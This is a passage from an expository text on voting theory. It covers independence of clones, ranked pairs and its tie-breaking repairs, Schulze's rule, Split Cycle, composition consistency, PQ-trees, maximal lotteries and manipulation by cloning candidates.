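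Ranked pairs gives larger majorities strict priority, so it will keep one majority of 10 even if that means overriding any number of majorities of 9. Tideman concedes that this might seem inappropriate, but he thinks any rule based only on margins must do this to be independent of clones.

### Why the proof needs different margins

Tideman could prove that ranked pairs is independent of clones only for elections in which no head-to-head contest is a tie and no two margins are equal. He made an exception for the margins of clones against the same outsider, which are always equal.

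The proof compares the final ranking with any other ranking. Among the pairs that the two rankings order differently, the final ranking must agree with the majority on the one with the largest margin. Otherwise the count would have kept that majority and ruled out the final ranking.

Suppose the final ranking puts some outsiders between two clones, with c above them and d below. Let x be the outsider among these whose contest with the clones has the largest margin, whoever won it. If the clones beat x, we move d up to just below c. If x beats the clones, we move c down to just above d. Either move changes only how one clone is ranked relative to these outsiders, and the new ranking agrees with the largest majority among the pairs that changed, so the original ranking cannot have been the final one.

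Clones therefore always finish next to one another, in a block. Their order within the block depends on their margins against each other. The block's position depends on margins that all the clones share, so deleting a clone shortens the block but does not move it.

If margins are equal, the order of the count is no longer fixed. Under Tideman's original rule, all candidates who finish first under at least one possible order of the tied majorities are tied. Tideman gives an example with three voters, who rank w, x, y, z; x, y, z, w; and z, y, w, x. Here y and z are clones, and all six majorities have a margin of 1. A count that begins with z over w, w over x and x over y produces the ranking z, w, x, y, which puts w and x between the clones.

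So the main step of the proof fails when margins tie. The criterion still holds in this example, since all four candidates tie for first place, and if either clone leaves, the other three tie. Tideman searched for a violation and found none. He conjectured that none existed and invited others to look for a proof or a counterexample.

### The counterexample of 1989

Zavist and Tideman settled the question two years later with a counterexample. It has seven candidates, of whom b and b′ are clones, and nine voters:

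| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | d, e, b, b′, f, a, c |
| 2 | e, b, b′, f, c, a, d |
| 3 | b, b′, f, c, a, d, e |
| 4 | c, f, a, d, e, b, b′ |
| 5 | d, c, a, e, b, b′, f |
| 6 | a, b′, b, c, d, e, f |
| 7 | a, c, b′, b, d, e, f |
| 8 | f, e, a, c, b′, b, d |
| 9 | f, e, b′, b, d, c, a |

Of the 21 majorities, ten have a margin of 3 and the rest a margin of 1. In the ten with a margin of 3, a, b, b′ and c each beat d; d beats e; e beats b and b′; b and b′ each beat f; and f beats a.

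Candidate a can win only if the count skips f's victory over a, and it skips that victory only if it has already kept a chain of victories from a to f. The only such chain among the larger majorities runs from a to d to e, then to b or b′, and then to f.

When both clones run, b′ can fill the place in the chain. Suppose we first take the victories of a, b and c over d, then d over e, e over b′ and b′ over f. This puts a, b and c at the top in some order, followed by d, e, b′ and f. Among the smaller majorities, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If we take c's victory over a last of these three, the final ranking is a, b, c, d, e, b′, f, and a wins.

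Without b′, candidate b has to fill the place in the chain, and so finishes below e. The count always keeps c's victory over d, so c finishes above d, e and b. Nothing then puts a above c, and c beats a by one vote, so c wins. Electing a requires two clones, one near the top to separate a from c and another near the bottom to connect e to f.

Candidate a, an outsider, can win when b′ stands but not when b′ leaves, so ranked pairs in its original form is not independent of clones. The failure requires equal margins, and *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) points out that these are rare when there are enough voters. The failure is much more likely in a committee of nine than in a national electorate.

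### Breaking ties with one voter's ranking

Zavist and Tideman repair the rule by using one voter's ranking to order the tied majorities. They write each pair of candidates with this voter's preferred candidate first. They then sort the pairs by first candidate, and those with the same first candidate by second, following the voter's order of preference each time. A voter who ranks the candidates a, b, c gives the order a–b, a–c, b–c. If a head-to-head contest is a tie, this voter's preference decides it. If the voter ranks some candidates equally, a random draw separates them.

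Take the three-voter cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all by one vote. The result depends on which voter breaks the ties:

| Tie-breaking voter | Order of the pairs | Majorities kept | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a–b, a–c, b–c | a over b, c over a | c |
| b, c, a | b–c, b–a, c–a | b over c, a over b | a |
| c, a, b | c–a, c–b, a–b | c over a, b over c | b |

Each voter's ranking, when used to set the order of the count, elects that voter's last choice. This can happen because the ranking controls only that order, while the majorities still determine who finishes above whom. Tideman's earlier paper used a different method, which picks a voter at random after the count and elects the tied candidate that voter ranks highest. Here, that method would elect the voter's first choice.

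The repair works because it treats clones consistently. If the pair of b′ and e comes before the pair of b and e, then the pair of b′ and d must also come before the pair of b and d. The order that elected a in the counterexample broke this pattern because it put the pair of b′ and e before the pair of b and e, but the pair of b and d before the pair of b′ and d. Zavist and Tideman prove that under a consistent order, clones always finish next to one another, and the rule is then independent of clones in every case.

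With the nine ballots of the counterexample, for instance, b wins if voter 1, 4 or 5 breaks the ties, c wins if voter 2, 8 or 9 does, and e wins if voter 3, 6 or 7 does. Candidate a never wins, and deleting b′ changes none of these results.

### Three versions compared

The original version's winners are also hard to compute. *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* (Brill and Fischer, 2012) shows that finding them is NP-complete, because the number of possible orders can become very large. Fixing the order of the tied pairs makes the problem easy, since a single count is then enough. The alternative vote has the same difficulty. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) reports that determining whether a candidate could win under some way of breaking ties is NP-hard, but finding the winner is easy once the tie-breaking order is known.

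The fixed-voter version is fast and independent of clones, but it gives one ballot a special role. In the three-voter cycle, choosing a different voter changes the winner. Holliday and Pacuit report a remedy Tideman suggested to them, which is to run the count once with each voter as the tie-breaker and declare a tie among all candidates who win at least one count. Each count is independent of clones, so the combined result is too. The extra work is modest because there is only one count per voter.

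| Version of ranked pairs | Independent of clones | Fast to compute | Treats voters equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every way of breaking ties | No | No | Yes |
| One fixed voter breaks ties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Union over all voters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The union is probably the best of the three for ordinary purposes, but Berker and colleagues show that only the fixed-voter version also satisfies composition consistency. The union can also leave several winners. In the three-voter cycle it produces a three-way tie, as any rule must if it treats all voters equally and all candidates equally.

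### Schulze's rule

Markus Schulze proposed another solution in 1997. His rule, also known as beat path, uses chains of head-to-head victories. If a beats b by 9 and b beats c by 4, there is a path from a to c with a strength of 4, the margin of its weakest link. For every two candidates x and y, the rule compares the strongest path from x to y with the strongest path from y to x, counting the strength as zero where no path exists. The candidate with the stronger path wins the comparison. The winners of the election are the candidates who lose no comparisons.

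In the profile with v, w, x, y and z, the direct path from v to w has strength 9. The return path, through x, has strength 7, because w beats x by 11 and x beats v by 7. The strongest path from v to x also has strength 9, and the one back has strength 7. The strongest paths from v to y and z have strength 3, and those back to v have strength 1. So v wins, as it does under ranked pairs.

The proof that the rule is independent of clones reroutes paths. If a path between two outsiders runs through a clone who leaves the election, one can send it through a remaining clone, who has the same margins against every outsider. If the path visits several clones, one can cut out everything between the first and the last, since removing links never weakens a path. The same method works for paths between a clone and an outsider.

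Deleting a clone therefore doesn't change any comparison that involves an outsider, and an outsider who beats one clone beats them all. If an outsider does beat them, no clone wins. Otherwise one of the clones must win, because Schulze's comparisons never form a cycle. All of this holds even when margins are equal, so the rule needs no special tie-breaker to be independent of clones.

Tideman also suspected that ranked pairs was the only rule with his four properties that uses only the margins and treats voters alike and candidates alike. Schulze's rule has all of these properties, so this second conjecture is false.

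In *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), Schulze presents his rule as a slight modification of minimax and cites simulations in which the two agreed in almost 99% of cases. That supports Tideman's view that minimax rarely goes wrong, at least in simulated elections. Schulze's rule has nevertheless become the most widely used rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. The Debian software project adopted it in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, and the Spanish city of Silla adopted it for referendums in 2016. Schulze counts more than 200 organisations using it as of October 2026, with over four million members in total.

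### Split Cycle

Holliday and Pacuit designed Split Cycle to limit spoiler effects beyond those that clones cause, and to stop candidates from losing because more of their supporters vote. Its procedure has two steps:

1. In every cycle of head-to-head victories, mark the victory with the smallest margin, or all of them if several are equally small.
2. Discard every marked victory. Those that remain count as defeats, and the winners are the candidates with no defeat.

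In the profile with v, w, x, y and z, this discards x's victory over v, the weakest victory in the cycle of clones, and z's one-vote victories over all three clones. That leaves v as the only undefeated candidate. Holliday and Pacuit prove that whenever Split Cycle has a single winner, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule elect the same candidate.

Split Cycle is independent of clones for much the same reason as Schulze's rule. If a cycle contains clones and outsiders, replacing all its clones with a single clone does not lower the smallest margin in the cycle. Removing a clone therefore cannot change whether one outsider defeats another, or whether an outsider defeats the clones. Split Cycle discards the weakest victory in every cycle, so the remaining defeats never form a cycle. This means that if no outsider defeats the clones, at least one clone is undefeated.

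Split Cycle differs from Schulze's rule when a candidate has a path to another without beating them directly. Suppose a beats f, f beats e, e beats d and d beats f, all by 4 votes, while a ties with both d and e. Under Schulze's rule, a eliminates d and e and wins alone. Under Split Cycle, the three victories among d, e and f cancel out, and a, d and e all win. Holliday and Pacuit doubt that anyone could explain to d's supporters why d should lose to a candidate who did not beat d. On the other hand, Schulze's rule avoids a three-way tie here.

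### What each rule gives up

Ranked pairs remains vulnerable to spoilers who are not clones. In a four-candidate example from Holliday and Pacuit, the majorities from largest to smallest are a over b, b over c, c over d and d over a, followed by smaller majorities for d over b and c over a. Ranked pairs keeps the three largest majorities and elects a.

When e enters, the two largest margins become c over e and e over b. These put c above b, so the count skips b's victory over c, which had kept c below a. It then keeps c over d and d over a, and c wins. Adding e therefore makes a lose, even though a beats e head to head. Holliday and Pacuit construct a similar example for Schulze's rule.

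Under Split Cycle, a candidate who would win without e, and who beats e head-to-head, still wins when e enters. Holliday and Pacuit call this property stability for winners. It holds because a new candidate can create cycles that cancel existing defeats, but can't create new defeats among the other candidates. In the example, however, a only ties with c for first place.

Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule have another flaw that Split Cycle avoids. Under both, a winning candidate x can lose because more voters who rank x first turn out. Under Split Cycle, each extra voter who ranks x first reduces every margin against x by one and the smallest margin in any cycle by at most one, so a cycle that cancelled a victory over x still does.

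Split Cycle pays for these guarantees with more ties. Holliday and Pacuit estimate its average number of winners when the electorate is very large:

| Candidates | Average number of winners |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.42 |
| 30 | 1.62 |

With seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, it produces several winners in only about 1% more profiles than Schulze's rule does. But it lacks the last of Tideman's four properties, because one extra ballot can't always break its ties.

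Holliday and Pacuit prove that no rule can satisfy both stability for winners and Tideman's condition on ties if it also handles three-candidate cycles in the usual way, by including the candidate with the smallest loss among the winners. They prefer to give up the condition on ties, and see no reason why a single vote should always be enough to break a tie. In their simulations with seven candidates, Schulze's rule violated stability for winners in over half of the profiles where it chose fewer winners than Split Cycle. The simulations used randomly generated preferences, so the share in real elections may be quite different.

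All three rules also let a candidate z change the winner by entering, even when every voter ranks z below another candidate, y. z's entry is harmless if every voter ranks z directly below y, because y and z are then clones, but it can change the winner if other candidates come between them on some ballots. Döring and colleagues propose a variant of ranked pairs, called River, that prevents this when margins differ or a suitable tie-breaker is in place. River also skips any majority against a candidate if it has already kept another majority against that candidate.

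In the profile with v, w, x, y and z, River keeps only four majorities, namely w over x, v over w, y over z, and one of the clones' three victories over y, so v wins again. River is also independent of clones and avoids the computational problem of the original ranked pairs. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds every candidate who wins under some way of breaking the ties.

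## Which clone should win: composition consistency

Tideman's criterion protects a clone set as a whole but leaves open which of its members wins. The voters may care a great deal about that. Berker and colleagues illustrate the problem with 12 voters and four candidates, of whom a₁ and a₂ are clones:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a₁, a₂, b, c |
| 2 | a₂, a₁, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a₂, a₁ |
| 3 | c, a₂, a₁, b |

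Under single transferable vote, a₂ has the fewest first places and drops out. Those 2 ballots pass to a₁, who then has 5. Next c drops out, and its 3 ballots also go to a₁, who beats b by 8 to 4. The result is consistent with independence of clones, because a₂ would win if a₁ withdrew. Yet 9 of the 12 voters prefer a₂ to a₁. Seven of those 9 rank b or c first, so their ballots don't affect which clone drops out.

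A party that cares which of its candidates wins therefore still has to think about whom to nominate. Supporters of a₂ would gain if a₁ stood aside. Berker and colleagues suggest this may help explain why the major US parties still hold primaries before elections that use single transferable vote, even though a party would not lose the seat by running several candidates.

### A vote in two stages

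Laffond, Lainé and Laslier (1996), in *Composition-consistent tournament solutions and social choice functions*, proposed a stricter condition that also governs the choice among clones. To apply it, divide the candidates into groups, each of which is either a clone set or a single candidate. Then use the same voting rule twice:

1. Treat each group as one candidate and find the winning groups. Every ballot ranks the groups in a definite order, because no voter ranks an outsider between two members of a group.
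2. Within each winning group, apply the rule to the members alone, using everyone's ballots.

A rule is composition-consistent if this procedure elects exactly the same candidates as the rule does when applied directly, for every profile and every such division. The definition applies to neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike.

In the 12-voter profile, let A be the group of a₁ and a₂. In the first stage, 5 voters rank A > b > c, 4 rank b > c > A, and 3 rank c > A > b. Single transferable vote eliminates c and elects A by 8 to 4. In the second stage, a₂ beats a₁ by 9 to 3. The direct vote elects a₁ instead, so single transferable vote is not composition-consistent.

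Composition consistency implies independence of clones. Let x be a member of a clone set C, and let the first stage treat C as one group and each outsider as a group of its own. The first-stage ballots are the same whether or not x runs, except that C has one member fewer without x. A neutral rule's result does not depend on what a group contains, so the same groups win in both cases. In the second stage, each winning group supplies at least one winner and losing groups supply none. So, as Tideman's two conditions require, some member of C wins with x on the ballot if and only if some member wins without x, and the same outsiders win in both cases. The converse is false, because single transferable vote meets both conditions but is not composition-consistent.

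### Clones, components and cloning consistency

The relation between independence of clones and composition consistency stayed unclear for years, partly because Laffond and colleagues gave two definitions of similar candidates. Their definition for ballots is equivalent to Tideman's clone sets, although Berker and colleagues think Laffond's group did not know of his work. Their other definition, a component, applies to a majority tournament, which records only who beats whom head to head. A component is a set of candidates such that each candidate outside the set either beats all of them or loses to all of them.

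When no head-to-head contest is tied, every clone set is a component, but some components are not clone sets. Suppose three voters have the rankings b > c > a > d, c > b > d > a, and a > c > b > d. Candidates a and b both beat d and both lose to c, so they form a component. But the first voter ranks c between them, so they are not clones. The only clones are b and c. Telling clones from candidates who merely have the same results requires the individual ballots, which the tournament does not include.

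In 2000, Laslier introduced a third idea, cloning consistency. Berker and colleagues point out that it differs from independence of clones in two ways, although *Cloning in Elections*, by Elkind and colleagues, describes the two as equivalent. Laslier counts candidates as clones only if every voter is indifferent between them, and he requires that if one clone wins, all of them win. Michelle and Charlotte would not qualify, since their supporters had a preference between the two. A joint victory is reasonable for Laslier's perfect clones, but not for clones in Tideman's sense, because a₁ would have to share the victory with a₂ after losing to a₂ by 9 to 3.

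### Finding every clone set

The two-stage vote requires knowing which candidates are clones. A clone set occupies consecutive places on every ballot, so one can find the clone sets by taking each run of consecutive places on the first ballot and checking whether its members also stay together on the others. A ranking of m candidates contains m(m + 1)/2 runs, including the m single candidates and the full list. If those are left out, ten candidates give 44 runs to check.

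Clone sets can lie inside one another or partly overlap. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011), in *Clone Structures in Voters' Preferences*, work out which patterns are possible, counting single candidates and the full list as clone sets for convenience. If two clone sets share a member, their union is also a clone set. Each voter ranks a candidate outside both sets either above or below the shared member, and therefore on the same side of everyone else in both sets. The shared members also form a clone set, and if neither set contains the other, so do each set's unshared members.

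Every possible pattern of clone sets is built by nesting two basic patterns. In the first, all voters rank a list of candidates or groups in one order or its exact reverse, and every run in that order is a clone set. Elkind and colleagues call this a "string of sausages". In the second, a "fat sausage", the candidates or groups form a clone set only when taken together, as in the three-voter cycle. Three voters are enough to create any pattern that can occur in a larger electorate.

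A PQ-tree shows the whole pattern in one diagram. Its leaves are the candidates, and each branching point, or node, represents a group. A P-node stands for a fat sausage, so its branches form a clone set only when all of them are combined. A Q-node stands for a string of sausages, so its branches have a fixed order and any run of neighbouring branches forms a clone set.

Berker and colleagues give an example with two voters, who rank the candidates a, b, c, d and d, c, a, b. The tree takes three steps to build:

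1. Candidates a and b are adjacent on both ballots, and no other clone set contains just one of them. Replace them with a single candidate, X.
2. The ballots are now X, c, d and d, c, X. One is the reverse of the other, so the top of the tree is a Q-node with the branches X, c and d, in that order.
3. Put a and b back under X. A node with only two branches fits both types, and the convention is to make it a P-node.

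```
        Q
      / | \
     P  c  d
    / \
   a   b
```

The P-node gives the clone set {a, b}. The runs of neighbours under the Q-node give two more, {a, b, c} and {c, d}. Because these two sets overlap at c, one cannot start by merging c and d. b and c are not clones, because the second voter ranks a between them.

With n voters and m candidates, the number of steps to build the tree grows no faster than n × m³. This is polynomial time, so exact clones are easy to find even in large elections.

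### What the trees are good for

The trees can speed up rules that are hard to compute. If a rule is composition-consistent, applying it to a few groups at a time still gives the right winner. Suppose 16 candidates form four clone sets of four, with no other clones. At most five elections with four candidates each can then replace one election with 16. For a rule whose computing time doubles with every extra candidate, this reduces the work from 65,536 units to at most 80.

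Brandt, Brill and Seedig (2011), in *On the Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Composition-Consistent Tournament Solutions*, apply this idea to rules that use only the majority tournament, using a similar tree of components. The difficulty depends mainly on what they call the decomposition degree. In a PQ-tree, this is the largest number of branches at any P-node, or two if there are no P-nodes. When there are no clones, the degree equals the number of candidates and the method saves no computation.

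Elkind and colleagues use the trees to make elections single-peaked. An election is single-peaked if one can arrange the candidates along a line, say from low taxes to high, so that every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Such elections have attractive rules that nobody can manipulate by voting insincerely. Clones can stop an election from being single-peaked, since voters who see little difference between two candidates may rank them in an order that fits no line. Their algorithm finds in polynomial time how to make the election single-peaked again while merging as few candidates as possible. One could then choose the median voter's favourite group and hold a second vote among its members. Elkind and colleagues also studied single-crossing elections, in which the voters are arranged along a line instead of the candidates. The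 corresponding problem for these elections is NP-hard unless the order of the voters is known in advance.

### Which rules pass

Berker and colleagues tested several rules that are independent of clones, and most of them turned out not to be composition-consistent. A profile of 15 voters defeats both Schulze's rule and Split Cycle:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | a₁, a₂, b, c |
| 5 | c, a₂, a₁, b |
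| 2 | b, c, a₁, a₂ |
| 2 | b, c, a₂, a₁ |

Both clones beat b by 7 votes, b beats c by 5, and c beats both clones by 3. Between the clones, a₁ wins by 1 vote, 8 to 7. In a two-stage vote, either rule first elects the group of clones, because c's victory over the group is the weakest in the cycle, and then elects a₁ alone from the group.

Split Cycle and Schulze's rule both produce a tie between a₁ and a₂, even though a₁ wins the direct vote by a majority of 1. Split Cycle discards that victory because it is the weakest link in the cycle from a₁ to a₂, b, c and back to a₁. Under Schulze's rule, each clone has a path of strength 3 to the other through b and c, so the direct majority makes no difference. In both cases, contests with outsiders cancel the majority's preference between the clones. The damage is smaller than under single transferable vote, since the clone that the majority prefers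 is still a co-winner.

The Schwartz set also fails composition consistency. If we add a clone of a directly below a on every ballot in the three-voter cycle, the Schwartz set includes the clone. The two-stage vote would exclude it because every voter prefers a.

Ranked pairs satisfies composition consistency if one fixed voter breaks the ties. Clones then always finish in a block, and contests with outsiders do not affect their order within it, so the candidate at the top of the winning block would also win the two-stage vote. In the 12-voter profile, the rule keeps the victories of a₂ over a₁ and b over c, both by 6, and then the clones' victories over b, by 4. It skips c's victories over the clones, by 2, and elects a₂.

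The version that combines the winners from letting each voter break the ties fails composition consistency. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Every head-to-head contest is tied, so the final ranking is that of whichever voter breaks the ties, and the combined winners are a and c. If a and b are grouped as clones, the group ties with c, and a ties with b within the group, so the two-stage vote elects all three.

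Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that returns complete rankings of the candidates can both be composition-consistent and treat voters equally. The same two voters show why. If we group a and b, symmetry between the voters requires both orders of the group and c, and both orders of a and b, so one of the resulting rankings is b, a, c. But b and c are also clones, and if we group them instead, no ranking can place a between them. The contradiction depends on tied contests, and Berker and colleagues expect that it can be avoided when the number of voters is odd.

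A rule that returns only winners can treat voters equally and still pass, as one version of the uncovered set does. This rule discards any candidate whom another candidate covers, and covering has two definitions. In the version that passes, y covers x if y beats x and every candidate who beats y also beats x. In Peter Fishburn's version, y covers x if every candidate who beats y also beats x but not every candidate who beats x also beats y, whether or not y beats x. The two versions agree when no head-to-head contest is tied.

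With ties, Fishburn's version is not even independent of clones. Suppose three voters rank b above three clones and three rank b below them. In each group, one voter ranks the clones in the order a₁, a₂, a₃, one in the order a₂, a₃, a₁, and one in the order a₃, a₁, a₂. Candidate b ties with every clone, while each clone loses to another clone. Nobody beats b, so b covers all the clones and wins alone. If a₃ leaves, nobody beats a₁, and a₁ and b are co-winners. Adding a₃ therefore keeps every clone from winning, and clones can hurt one another in this way under minimax too. In the other version b covers nobody, and all four candidates win.

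### Repairing a rule

The repair by Berker and colleagues, which makes any neutral rule independent of clones, also makes it composition-consistent. It proceeds down the PQ-tree:

1. Build the tree and start at the top.
2. At a P-node, apply the rule to the branches as if each were one candidate. Continue down every winning branch.
3. At a Q-node, apply the rule to the first two branches only. If the first wins, continue down the first. If the second wins, continue down the last branch. If they tie, continue down all of them.
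4. Elect every candidate reached at the end of a branch.

At a Q-node, it is enough to compare the first two branches, because every voter ranks the branches either in order or in reverse. The vote between any earlier branch and any later one therefore splits the same way as the vote between the first two. If the second branch beats the first, the last branch beats all the others.

In the 12-voter profile, the top of the tree is a P-node with three branches, A, b and c. Ordinary plurality elects b with 4 first places, against 3 for a₁, 2 for a₂ and 3 for c. Repaired plurality first chooses A with 5 votes, against 4 for b and 3 for c, and then elects a₂ over a₁ by 9 votes to 3.

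The camera contest has a single Q-node, with Sony, Nikon and Kodak in a line. Ordinary veto elects Nikon, which nobody ranks last. Repaired veto compares only Sony and Nikon, and Sony wins by 60 to 40. The repair thus treats accidental clones the same as real ones.

The repaired rule gives the same result as the original when a profile contains no clones, and a rule that is already composition-consistent never changes. The repair preserves equal treatment of voters, the guarantee of a single winner, and the election of Condorcet winners. Computing the repaired rule requires building the tree and running the original rule at most m times, each time on no more candidates than the decomposition degree. The original ranked pairs rule is hard to compute when there are many candidates, but the repaired version is manageable if the degree is small.

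Monotonicity and participation survive only for changes that leave the clone sets intact. An example with 11 voters shows how participation can fail:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a₁, a₂, a₃, b |
| 4 | a₃, a₁, a₂, b |
| 2 | a₂, a₃, a₁, b |
| 3 | b, a₁, a₂, a₃ |

Repaired plurality elects the group of three clones by 8 to 3, then chooses a₁, who has 5 first places within the group. If one more voter ranks the candidates a₁, b, a₂, a₃, this ballot breaks up the clone set and no other clone set remains, so ordinary plurality applies. a₃ then wins with 4 votes, so the new voter's ballot has changed the winner from their first choice to their last.

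A third property with the same limitation concerns candidates with no chance of winning. The Smith set is the smallest set of candidates who all beat everyone outside it. Adding a candidate outside this set never changes the result under Schulze's rule, but it can under the repaired version. In the 15-voter profile, repaired Schulze elects a₁ alone. If a candidate z enters, 13 voters rank z last, and the two voters with the ranking b, c, a₁, a₂ place z between a₁ and a₂. Then z loses heavily to everyone, but a₁ and a₂ are no longer clones, so the result reverts to a tie between them. A supporter of a₂ would thus have a reason to nominate a hopeless candidate, which is the kind of incentive the repair is supposed to remove.

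### Deciding whether to stand

Berker and colleagues also consider the candidates' own decisions to run or withdraw. They define the distance between two candidates as one less than the size of the smallest clone set that contains both, using the full set of candidates if no smaller clone set does. In the 12-voter profile, a₁ is at distance 1 from a₂ and at distance 3 from b and c. Each candidate wants the winner to be as close to them as possible, and the worst result for everyone is that nobody runs.

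Under plurality, b wins the 12-voter election if all four candidates run. If a₂ withdraws, a₁ wins with 5 votes. Candidate a₂ prefers that outcome, so it has a reason to withdraw. Under a rule that is independent of clones and always elects a single winner, running is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as withdrawing whatever the others do.

To prove this, suppose the other candidates' decisions are fixed and a's entry changes the winner from c to b. Any clone set that contains both a and c contains the winner when a stays out, so by independence of clones it must also contain the winner, b, when a enters. Hence b is at least as close to a as c is. If a itself wins after entering, that is even better for a.

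This contrasts with a well-known result by Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton, who allowed candidates to have any preferences about one another as long as each liked their own victory best. They showed that, among rules that elect any candidate whom all voters rank first, only dictatorship by one voter always gives every candidate a reason to stay in the race when all the others run. The more positive theorem depends on assuming that candidates' sympathies follow the clone sets. That is plausible for members of a party with a shared programme, but a politician may well prefer an outsider to a bitter rival from the same party.

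Even when running is a dominant strategy, candidates may not realise it. The economist Shengwu Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of any alternative. Under single transferable vote, running is not obviously dominant for a₁, because c can win if a₁ runs and b does not, whereas a₂ might win if a₁ withdraws. A cautious a₁ who compares these two possibilities might stay out.

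Composition consistency lets officials work down the PQ-tree and wait to ask candidates whether they want to run until the count reaches their smallest clone set. By then a₁ knows that the group A has won. The worst result for a₁ if it runs is a victory for a₂, which is also the best result if it withdraws. Running is therefore an obviously dominant strategy, and Berker and colleagues prove that this holds for every candidate under any repaired rule.

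The parties could compete under their own names first, and the winning party could then hold its primary with all voters taking part. Under a composition-consistent rule, this gives the same result as a single vote. The theorem requires this later timing. If a₁ had to decide at the start, c could still win when b stayed out, because 7 of the 12 voters prefer c to both clones.

### Maximal lotteries

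Composition consistency has a particularly strong consequence for rules that may choose the winner by lottery, giving each candidate a probability of winning. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) adapts the two clone conditions to these rules. Its cloning-consistency, which is a version of Tideman's criterion and differs from Laslier's property of the same name, requires that clones not affect the probabilities of candidates outside their group. Composition consistency also requires the clones to divide their group's probability in the same proportions as they would if only they were running.

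Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, satisfies independence of clones but not composition consistency. In the 12-voter profile, it elects a₁ with probability 3/12 and a₂ with probability 2/12. Their total of 5/12 would be the same if only one of them ran. But if the two ran alone, a₂ would get 9/12 and a₁ 3/12, so composition consistency requires a₂ to have the larger share of that total.

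The alternative is a maximal lottery, which Fishburn studied in 1984. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name a candidate. The player whose candidate wins the head-to-head contest receives the majority margin from the other player. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing a candidate at random that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent names. If p(x) is the probability of candidate x and m(x, y) is the majority margin of x over y, the condition is that for every candidate y,

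Σₓ p(x) · m(x, y) ≥ 0.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such lottery exists, and linear programming can find one quickly. If the number of voters is odd, there is exactly one. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins with certainty.

In the 12-voter profile, the group A beats b by 4, b beats c by 6 and c beats A by 2. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 1/2, b 1/6 and c 1/3. Against an opponent who names b, for instance, A gains 4 × 1/2 = 2 on average and c loses 6 × 1/3 = 2, so the result is even. Within the group, a₂ beats a₁ and receives all of the group's 1/2. The method is composition-consistent because clones have equal margins against every outsider, so a player can choose a group first and then a member without doing any worse.

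Brandl and colleagues prove that, under mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies both composition consistency and population-consistency. Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates would both accept a lottery, the combined electorate accepts it too. It is a weaker form of the consistency condition in Goto's theorem about plurality. Without lotteries, no reasonably decisive rule satisfies both properties. The theorem still holds if one replaces composition consistency with Brandl and colleagues' weaker clone condition and also requires the method to elect Condorcet winners.

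The original proof described an electorate by the share of voters who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to electorates with a definite number of voters and weakens one background condition. It also shows that the theorem requires an unlimited supply of potential candidates. With a finite supply of at least four, other methods satisfy both properties, but they can select only lotteries that are at least approximately maximal.

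Brandl and colleagues concede that choosing a US president by lottery would be highly controversial. They think maximal lotteries are better suited to small, recurring decisions, such as where a group of coworkers should have lunch. Maximal lotteries also leave less to chance than random dictatorship, because they choose at random only when there is no Condorcet winner or when several candidates tie. In simulations with up to 30 candidates, fewer than four on average had any chance of winning.

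Declaring every candidate with a positive probability a co-winner avoids the draw. The resulting rule, the essential set, is composition-consistent and elects Condorcet winners, but it loses population-consistency. It is also less decisive. In the 12-voter profile, it excludes a₁ but leaves a₂, b and c tied.

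## Manipulation by cloning, and how it differs from adding a new candidate

A single profile can show that a rule fails Tideman's criterion, but this is of little use to a campaign manager, who needs to know whether cloning could elect a particular candidate in a particular election. Elkind and colleagues model this problem by treating cloning as a campaign tool with a target, a chance of failure and a budget, whereas earlier work treated it as a fault that a good voting rule should prevent and put no limit on who could be cloned or how often.

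They concede that recruiting someone similar enough to an existing candidate may be very difficult, or even impossible, in real elections. But they describe two settings in which they think the model fits well. In one, each party can nominate several candidates for the same post. Voters who don't follow politics closely are likely to see a party's candidates as clones, so a manager can decide how many clones to field. The manager might even influence the number of rival candidates, for example by accusing another party of giving voters too little choice.

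In the other setting, software agents vote on a joint plan. An agent can easily propose minor variations of a plan already on the list, and each variation is in effect a clone.

Both examples depend on voters who make only rough comparisons. If even one well-informed voter ranks a rival between two party colleagues, the colleagues no longer form a clone set. Likewise, an agent that calculates an exact score for every plan may score a competing plan between two variations of another plan.

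### Replacing candidates with clones

In the model, the manager can replace any candidate with a block of k clones. The block takes the original's place on every ballot, and each voter can rank the clones within it in any order. The number k includes the original, so k = 1 changes nothing and k = 3 adds two candidates.

This is essentially the definition of clones that Zavist and Tideman used, except that the manager can clone several candidates at once. These can include opponents, as in Tideman's school election.

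In a plurality election with 16 voters, a and b have 6 first places each and c has 4. The manager wants c to win and replaces a and b with two clones each. If each pair splits its votes 3–3, c wins with 4. If either pair splits them 5–1, the more popular clone beats c. The result depends on both the number of clones, which the manager chooses, and how they are ranked, which the voters choose.

### Three standards of success

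Elkind and colleagues therefore define success in terms of the order of the clones:

- A cloning is **0⁺-successful** if the preferred candidate or one of its clones wins under at least one ordering.
- It is **q-successful** if this happens with probability at least q when voters order the clones at random.
- It is **1-successful** if it happens under every ordering.

A tie for first place counts as a win. The preferred candidate also must not have been winning already, because then there would be nothing to manipulate.

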